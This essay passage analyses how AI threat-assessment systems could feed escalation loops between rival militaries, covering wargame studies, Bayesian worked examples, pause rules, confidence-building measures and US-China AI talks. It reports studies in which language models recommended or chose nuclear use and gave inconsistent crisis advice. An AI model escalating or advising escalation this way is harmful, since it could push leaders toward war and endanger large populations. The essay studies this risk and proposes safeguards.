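Some changes to prompts and settings make models much more restrained. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports a wargame in which each nation took an average of 32 actions, 0.08 of them nuclear. Adding a prompt that asked the models to reflect eliminated nuclear actions and cut violent escalation by more than 80%. Reducing the randomness of their answers also cut violent escalation by more than 80%. The averages come from only ten simulations of each version.

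Prompts can still push newer models toward escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion, though Claude Opus 4.7 escalated least overall. Payne expected later versions to replace the models he tested soon, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of his game with any of them.

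### How much the set-up decides

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2 and got very different results. In Payne's games, it reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17% of open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. In Touchent's study, it recommended a launch in at least 93% of runs, whatever the scenario or language. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers about crises. The studies measured different things, but the results differ too much for a fixed tendency in the model to explain them.

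The rules of the simulations probably explain much of the difference in results. In Touchent's prompt, the leadership expected to win, and the opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues asked one question at a time, with no territory to win. Both studies asked models to advise instead of decide, so an advisory role alone does not make models restrained. A warning system's job differs from both advising and deciding because it has to estimate what the rival will do. Of these studies, only Payne's measured such forecasts.

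Payne anticipates the criticism that his Cold War setting primed the models to behave as they did. He replies that some historical grounding is useful, that every model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently from one another under the same conditions. Those differences show that the setting did not determine everything, but it may still have made all three models more aggressive than they would otherwise have been. Having each model play both sides doesn't rule this out, because both sides were in the same Cold War setting. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings.

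The models also had nothing to lose, and Payne suggests they may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. The experts in the CSIS games faced no real danger either, but they could imagine the consequences for people they knew.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that such studies assume something no government would do, because leaders do not want to hand their most important decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. It also says that Payne's models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, but that figure is the share of games in which at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use. By Payne's count, models went that far in 28 of the 616 choices they made before the final turn of a game, or under 5%. Some of the 28 may have been threats against cities, which his scale places above limited use.

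Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he defends the games as a way to explore crises and to prepare for AI that helps people assess them. The objection is strong against a machine launching missiles, but the feedback loop requires only that an AI estimate persuade someone to order a precaution. AI Frontiers itself warns that AI could add to human miscalculation and leave leaders less time to decide.

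For that more modest role, inconsistency may matter as much as aggression. Jensen and colleagues put each crisis question to a model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, the model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. If a threat-assessment system varied as much, A's decision to go on alert could depend on which run its commander saw.

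## Measures that could dampen the loop

When a model gives different answers to the same question, A's staff can run it many times and show the commander the full range. This is easy, but it doesn't help if every run contains the same mistake, such as a likelihood ratio of 9 for B's alert. Other measures target A's estimate, A's response, or what each side can learn about the other. Researchers have tested very few of them on anything resembling a military warning system.

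### Correcting the estimate

The most direct measure is to give the model a record of A's own deployments. The model could then compare B's alert with what a frightened but peaceful B would do, the correction that kept A's estimate at 3.3%. If secrecy prevents this, planners could supply a daily figure for how active A's forces look from outside, without revealing the orders or reasons behind that activity.

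The model would also need a figure for how often a peaceful B responds to A's alerts, but A's records contain few relevant days. Analysts could supply a rough range instead, since any figure above about 25% keeps A's estimate below the threshold for the second alert.

A's agencies also need to track where each report came from, so that they don't mistake an ally's bulletin for fresh evidence when it repeats A's own airbase reading. They could attach a code to each observation and ask allies to keep it in any report that draws on that observation. The code would show that two reports share a source without revealing the source.

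Experiments by Huang and colleagues on relayed reports give this measure some support, although the reports were invented and the labels were always correct. An ally might remove the code to protect an agent, and a double agent could supply the same false story through two apparently separate sources.

### Weighing explanations by their consequences

In its 1990 report on the war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed "comparative risk assessment" for cases in which the cause of a rival's behaviour remains uncertain. It criticised the 1984 estimates for defending one strong conclusion and explaining away facts that didn't fit. The Board wanted analysts to set out each major explanation in full and weigh it by both the probability that it is correct and the risk to the country of wrongly rejecting it.

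The Board suggested three explanations for Soviet behaviour in 1984. Soviet leaders might have been using propaganda and deception to delay new American weapons and isolate the United States from its allies. They might have exaggerated the American threat because of a power struggle or a weak economy. Or they might really have feared a nuclear first strike. The Board accepted that an analyst at the time could reasonably have thought one of the first two was the most likely. But wrongly rejecting the third would have been much more dangerous than wrongly rejecting either of the others, so it deserved serious attention even if it was less likely.

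The Board gave no numbers, but A can apply the same method to B's alert. A sees this alert after the ambiguous reading in 819 cases. B is preparing an attack in 27 of them. In another 99, B is peaceful and would have gone on alert anyway, and in the remaining 693, B is peaceful and reacting to A.

Suppose A loses 50 if it wrongly dismisses an attack. If it wrongly dismisses B's fear, it loses 5 by arming its aircraft and creates a 3% chance of a war in which it would lose another 100, for a total expected loss of 8. If it misreads an unrelated alert, it loses only the 5 from arming its aircraft.

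| Explanation of B's alert | Probability | Loss if A wrongly rejects it | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is reacting to A's alert | 84.6% | 8 | 6.8 |
| B is preparing an attack | 3.3% | 50 | 1.6 |
| B has an unrelated reason | 12.1% | 5 | 0.6 |

An attack is the least probable explanation but has the second-highest product. A should therefore keep looking for signs of one while avoiding steps that would frighten B. Some precautions help in both cases. For example, A could prepare crews to repair runways, which would limit the damage from an attack without making A's aircraft any readier to launch one.

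The cost-loss rule accounts only for the chance of an attack, whereas this method also accounts for B's fear. The method's weakness is that the losses are guesses, and an official who wants an alert can argue for a larger loss estimate. The Advisory Board doubted that any simple organisational change would make analysts work this way unless policymakers insisted on it. There appears to be no published test of whether the method leads to better decisions.

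### Choosing steps that provoke less

In his RSIS commentary, Dennis Phua proposes four questions for leaders to ask before they act on a warning from an AI system:

- Will other countries be able to see the response?
- Can leaders undo it if they learn that the warning was wrong?
- Will it tie them to promises that are hard to withdraw?
- Will it leave them with fewer choices before they are sure what is happening?

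A public promise to an ally costs little money but does badly on all four criteria. Putting more analysts on duty does well on all four. A's first alert has mixed results, because A can reverse it within days but B can see the aircraft move.

A could therefore split the first alert in two. Suppose the hidden part, such as checking aircraft inside their hangars and telling crews to stay near their phones, costs 0.4 and would avoid a loss of 20 in an attack. The visible part costs 0.6 and would avoid a loss of 30. Both are worthwhile under the basic cost-loss rule at a 2.9% chance of attack. But in the earlier example, the first alert also raised the chance of war enough to add an expected loss of 0.5. If the visible part causes all of that added loss, A gains about 0.19 by taking the hidden steps and loses about 0.22 by adding the visible ones.

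Hidden steps have disadvantages too. They cannot deter B if it really is planning an attack, whereas the American alert of October 1973 was partly intended to be seen. B may also discover them and find secret preparations more alarming than open ones.

Phua's questions are a sensible checklist based on reasoning about past crises, but nobody appears to have tested whether using them improves commanders' decisions.

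### Pausing for review

A government can also require a pause between a warning and the order that follows it. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, base their version on the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. States would agree on a measure of escalation that could include the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If this measure rose too quickly, AI systems on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action while surveillance continued.

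They acknowledge that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the pause. They reply that the measure could cover subtler forms of aggression, that defenders could still respond proportionately, and that losing a skirmish is better than starting a wider war. This reply is reasonable for a border clash, but less so when a country could lose most of its air force on the ground. The proposal would also need a treaty and a way to check that every side's software obeyed it.

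A could introduce a simpler pause on its own, before any fighting. Suppose A's naive system estimates a 21.4% chance of attack, and A's rules require a six-hour review before anyone arms the aircraft. If the estimate is right and 5% of planned attacks would come during those six hours, waiting has an expected loss of about 0.5 (21.4% × 5% × 50). If the review instead finds that the estimate should be 3.3%, A avoids an alert whose losses would have exceeded its expected benefit by about 3.4.

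On these figures, the review is worthwhile if it has more than about a 14% chance of finding such an error. If 25% of planned attacks would come during the review, the threshold would be 44%. Both thresholds would be lower if the calculation included the danger of provoking B.

A pause by one side, A, can help even if the other side, B, does not pause, because loop gain depends on the product of both sides' reactions. But if A always approves the alert after a six-hour pause, the pause slows the loop without reducing its gain. B could also learn about the pause and attack during it, so A would need a rule that ends the pause as soon as strong independent evidence arrives.

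The historical evidence for pausing is suggestive at best. Perroots's decision not to match the Soviet alert in 1983 turned out well, but no rule required him to wait. The five-second halt in E-mini trading in 2010 came just before prices stabilised, but it stopped every trader in that market at once.

### Notice, observers and hotlines

Confidence-building measures are arrangements between rivals meant to reduce misreading. They have historically included information exchanges, limits on military activity and verification, according to Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for the UN's disarmament research institute.

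Europe has the longest experience with military confidence-building measures. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the two Cold War blocs and neutral states agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 lowered the threshold and added inspections that the host could not refuse. The Vienna Document succeeded it in 1990, and the 2011 version requires states to give 42 days' notice of most exercises with at least 9,000 troops and to invite observers if there are at least 13,000. A state can also ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the other must reply within 48 hours.

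Announcing exercises helps because it separates routine activity from activity that needs an explanation. Suppose there are 10,000 periods in which A is not on alert, and B is preparing an attack in 100 of them. As before, B goes on alert in 90 of those 100 and in 990 of the 9,900 peaceful ones. Suppose 900 of those 990 peaceful alerts are exercises, and B announces them all. The value of the announcements then depends on how often B would announce a false exercise to hide an attack.

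| False announcements | Chance of attack after an announced alert | Chance of attack after an unannounced alert |
|---|---|---|
| Before no attacks | 0% | 50% |
| Before half of attacks | 4.8% | 33% |
| Before all attacks | 9.1% | 0% |

Without advance notice of exercises, the chance of an attack would be 8.3% after any alert by B. With notice, if B would lie half the time, the chance is lower than that after an announced exercise and much higher after an unannounced alert. If B would always lie, the chance after an announced exercise is slightly above 8.3%.

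Advance notice also has to reach the people or software that interpret the activity. Norway had announced its 1995 rocket launch, but the message did not reach the Russian radar operators. An AI system could likewise miss an announcement sent by diplomatic letter if nobody entered it into the system's data.

Observers can provide stronger evidence than announcements. Suppose A, with its estimate at 3.3%, asks to send observers to B's airfields. Suppose also that a peaceful B would agree 60% of the time and a B preparing an attack would agree 5% of the time. Agreement would lower A's estimate to 0.3%, so A could cancel its first alert. Refusal would raise it to 7.5%. However, the observers might also learn how to attack B's airfields.

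A verbal assurance over a hotline is much weaker evidence, because an attacker can give one too. If a peaceful B would offer it 95% of the time and an attacking B 90% of the time, A's estimate falls only from 3.3% to 3.1%. A hotline is more useful for passing on facts that the other side can check, such as the end date of an exercise.

Governments may also close a hotline when they most need it. Beijing suspended its hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. In November 2023, the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have rarely used it since.

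### When an exercise hides an attack

Attackers have used exercises as cover several times. Soviet-led forces held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia before invading it in August 1968, and Egypt disguised its preparations for the October 1973 attack as a large annual exercise. The Advisory Board believed that Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared an American first strike hidden behind an exercise.

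The Vienna Document does not require advance notice of exercises that begin without warning to the troops involved, and Russia held many such exercises from 2013 onwards. A government can also avoid the requirement to invite observers by reporting a troop number just below the threshold. Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, slightly too few to require observers, while Western governments believed the real number was several times higher.

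In early 2022, Russia assembled well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine and denied it planned to invade. Some of them were in Belarus for an exercise that was due to end on 20 February. Ukraine requested an explanation under the Vienna Document and said Russia had failed to provide one within the required 48 hours. On 20 February, Belarus announced that the exercise would continue. Russia invaded four days later, partly from Belarusian territory.

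The agreement produced some evidence of Russia's intentions, although it did not prevent the attack or force Russia to reveal its plans. A peaceful government would have had more reason to answer and to send its troops home on time. But Russia had also failed to give satisfactory answers to Ukraine's questions about a similar build-up in spring 2021, and it did not invade that year. Its silence in 2022 was therefore a weaker warning than it looks in hindsight.

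The agreement's effect in quieter years is harder to judge. European armies notified one another of many exercises and inspected each other's forces without a crisis, but most of those exercises would probably have passed peacefully anyway. The record suggests that notice and inspection work reasonably well between governments that want to reassure each other, but poorly against one that has decided to attack.

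### True warnings that the correction hides

An attacker could exploit the corrected estimate in a similar way. If B is planning an attack, its alert still raises A's estimate to only 3.3%, so A does not arm its aircraft.

Of the 819 occasions when B goes on alert after A does, 27 come before a planned attack. A naive system would order the second alert every time, which would cost 4,095 and avoid losses of 1,350. The corrected system would never order it on this evidence. The correction saves A 2,745 overall, even without counting any wars that the extra alerts might provoke, but it leaves A less prepared for all 27 attacks. A government that cares most about avoiding a surprise attack may therefore reject the correction.

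B could also exploit the correction by provoking A's first alert with some suspicious activity, then preparing openly for an attack while appearing to react. The busy airbase followed by B's alert would justify an estimate of 21.4% if A had not gone on alert, but only 3.3% once A has.

To catch such an attack, A needs an indicator that B's fear would be unlikely to produce. Suppose one appears before 60% of attacks but in only 3% of cases where a peaceful B is on alert. Its likelihood ratio of 20 would raise A's estimate from 3.3% to about 41%. A would then order the second alert about 40 times, about 16 of them before a real attack. These alerts would cost 200 and avoid losses of about 810. A would still miss the other 11 attacks.

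The indicator has to be rare when B is peaceful, even if B is frightened. If a peaceful B on alert showed it 20% of the time, the ratio would fall to 3 and A's estimate would reach only 9.3%, just below the threshold at which A arms its aircraft.

Timing is one of the more promising indicators, because preparations that began before A's alert cannot be a reaction to it. Equipment for advancing into another country, such as mobile bridges or loaded landing ships, is also more informative than dispersed aircraft, as is the behaviour of third parties who know the plan. On the night of 4 October 1973, the Soviet Union began evacuating the families of its advisers from Egypt and Syria, which would have been an unlikely response to anything Israel had done.

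Other signs are harder to classify. The KGB told its officers to watch blood banks, and in January 2022 American officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. Blood doesn't keep for long, so an army has little reason to stockpile it near a border for show. But an army that expects to be attacked needs blood too, so the evidence of a planned attack is strongest if the supplies moved before the other side raised its readiness.

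Intelligence about a rival's orders can be more useful than any of these, although it is hard to obtain and sometimes false. The United States and Britain publicly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly because they had information about Russian plans. Several European governments saw the same build-up but doubted that Russia would attack. Visible military activity fitted more than one explanation both then and before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

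These indicators make the correction safer to use, but there have been too few attacks to measure their likelihood ratios well. An attacker that knows which signs A relies on can try to hide them. Keeping the list secret makes this harder, but it also prevents a peaceful B from knowing which actions to avoid.

### Testing and rules for military AI

A and B could try to reassure each other about their warning systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum in which rivals would share information about military systems that use machine learning. His model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft. He also mentions possible agreements on human involvement in early warning. He treats a political declaration on the responsible military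 use of AI, which sixty countries have endorsed, as a start towards shared norms.

Rules for ships are easier to check than rules for software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, describes the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can establish whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

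They propose research on which parts of a military system, such as its code, training data or logs, rivals could inspect without learning secrets. They also suggest monitoring the computing power used for military AI, if research shows that it is closely related to risk. They acknowledge several objections, including that transparency can reveal weaknesses to an enemy. They think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and see confidence-building measures as a more immediate option.

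A joint test might avoid some of these problems. A and B could agree on a set of invented crises, run their own systems on them in private and exchange only the results. One version of each crisis would include an alert by A before B's alert, and another would leave out A's alert. If A's system gave the same estimate both times, B would have reason to worry that A would mistake B's fear for aggression.

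The test would be useful even if neither side trusted the other's results, because each would learn about its own system. It would be less useful as reassurance, since A could submit a different model from the one it uses. It could also help an attacker. If B worked out A's ratios and its 10% threshold, B would know that A, starting from 3.3%, would not arm its aircraft until further evidence had a combined ratio of about 3.3. There appears to be no public record of rival militaries holding such a test.

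### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement applies to the most dangerous possible outcome of the loop but not to the earlier steps, so a leader who ordered an alert because of a mistaken estimate would still be complying with it.

The United States and China discussed AI again in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first dialogue on AI as part of the countries' trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to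 set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

The fact sheet says that both leaders agreed to use this term, but Chinese accounts still use the ordinary word for artificial intelligence. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), for example, calls the talks the China-US AI dialogue. The missing details matter more than the difference in names. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no start date for the channel and that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what information the two sides would share.

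Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover events such as an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

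A channel of this kind might not help A and B. Their loop can run without a malfunction, so neither side would have an incident to report. To use the channel, A would have to tell B that a warning from its system had led to the alert, which would reveal something about how A detects attacks.

China's priorities for the next round also seem to be mainly about accidents. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a repost from an account linked to Chinese state media, describes three aims: common definitions of serious risk, rules for reporting events such as a model escaping control, and a larger role for other countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described a similar channel for serious incidents in a speech on 10 November and said the two sides would also share testing methods. Fuller accounts of his speech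 refer to testing advanced models before release, which is different from testing how military warning systems react to each other.

A separate military negotiation is more relevant to the loop. On 26 September, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication and prevention. A working group of defence officials on the subject first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to UA.News, the Pentagon said they had discussed ways to exchange information promptly, but gave no details of any specific agreement. If the final memorandum covered unusual alerts and exercises, A could use it to explain why its aircraft had moved.

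Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding that people would take part in every military decision involving AI, and that AI would not conduct major operations autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the account of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

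The agreement that Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems, and that the American side has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance.

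Even a strict version of this rule would leave the loop largely intact, because people already give the orders in the running example. It would help only if those people had the time and information to question an estimate. The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public report yet appears to confirm that it took place, and neither government has said that military warning systems were on the agenda.
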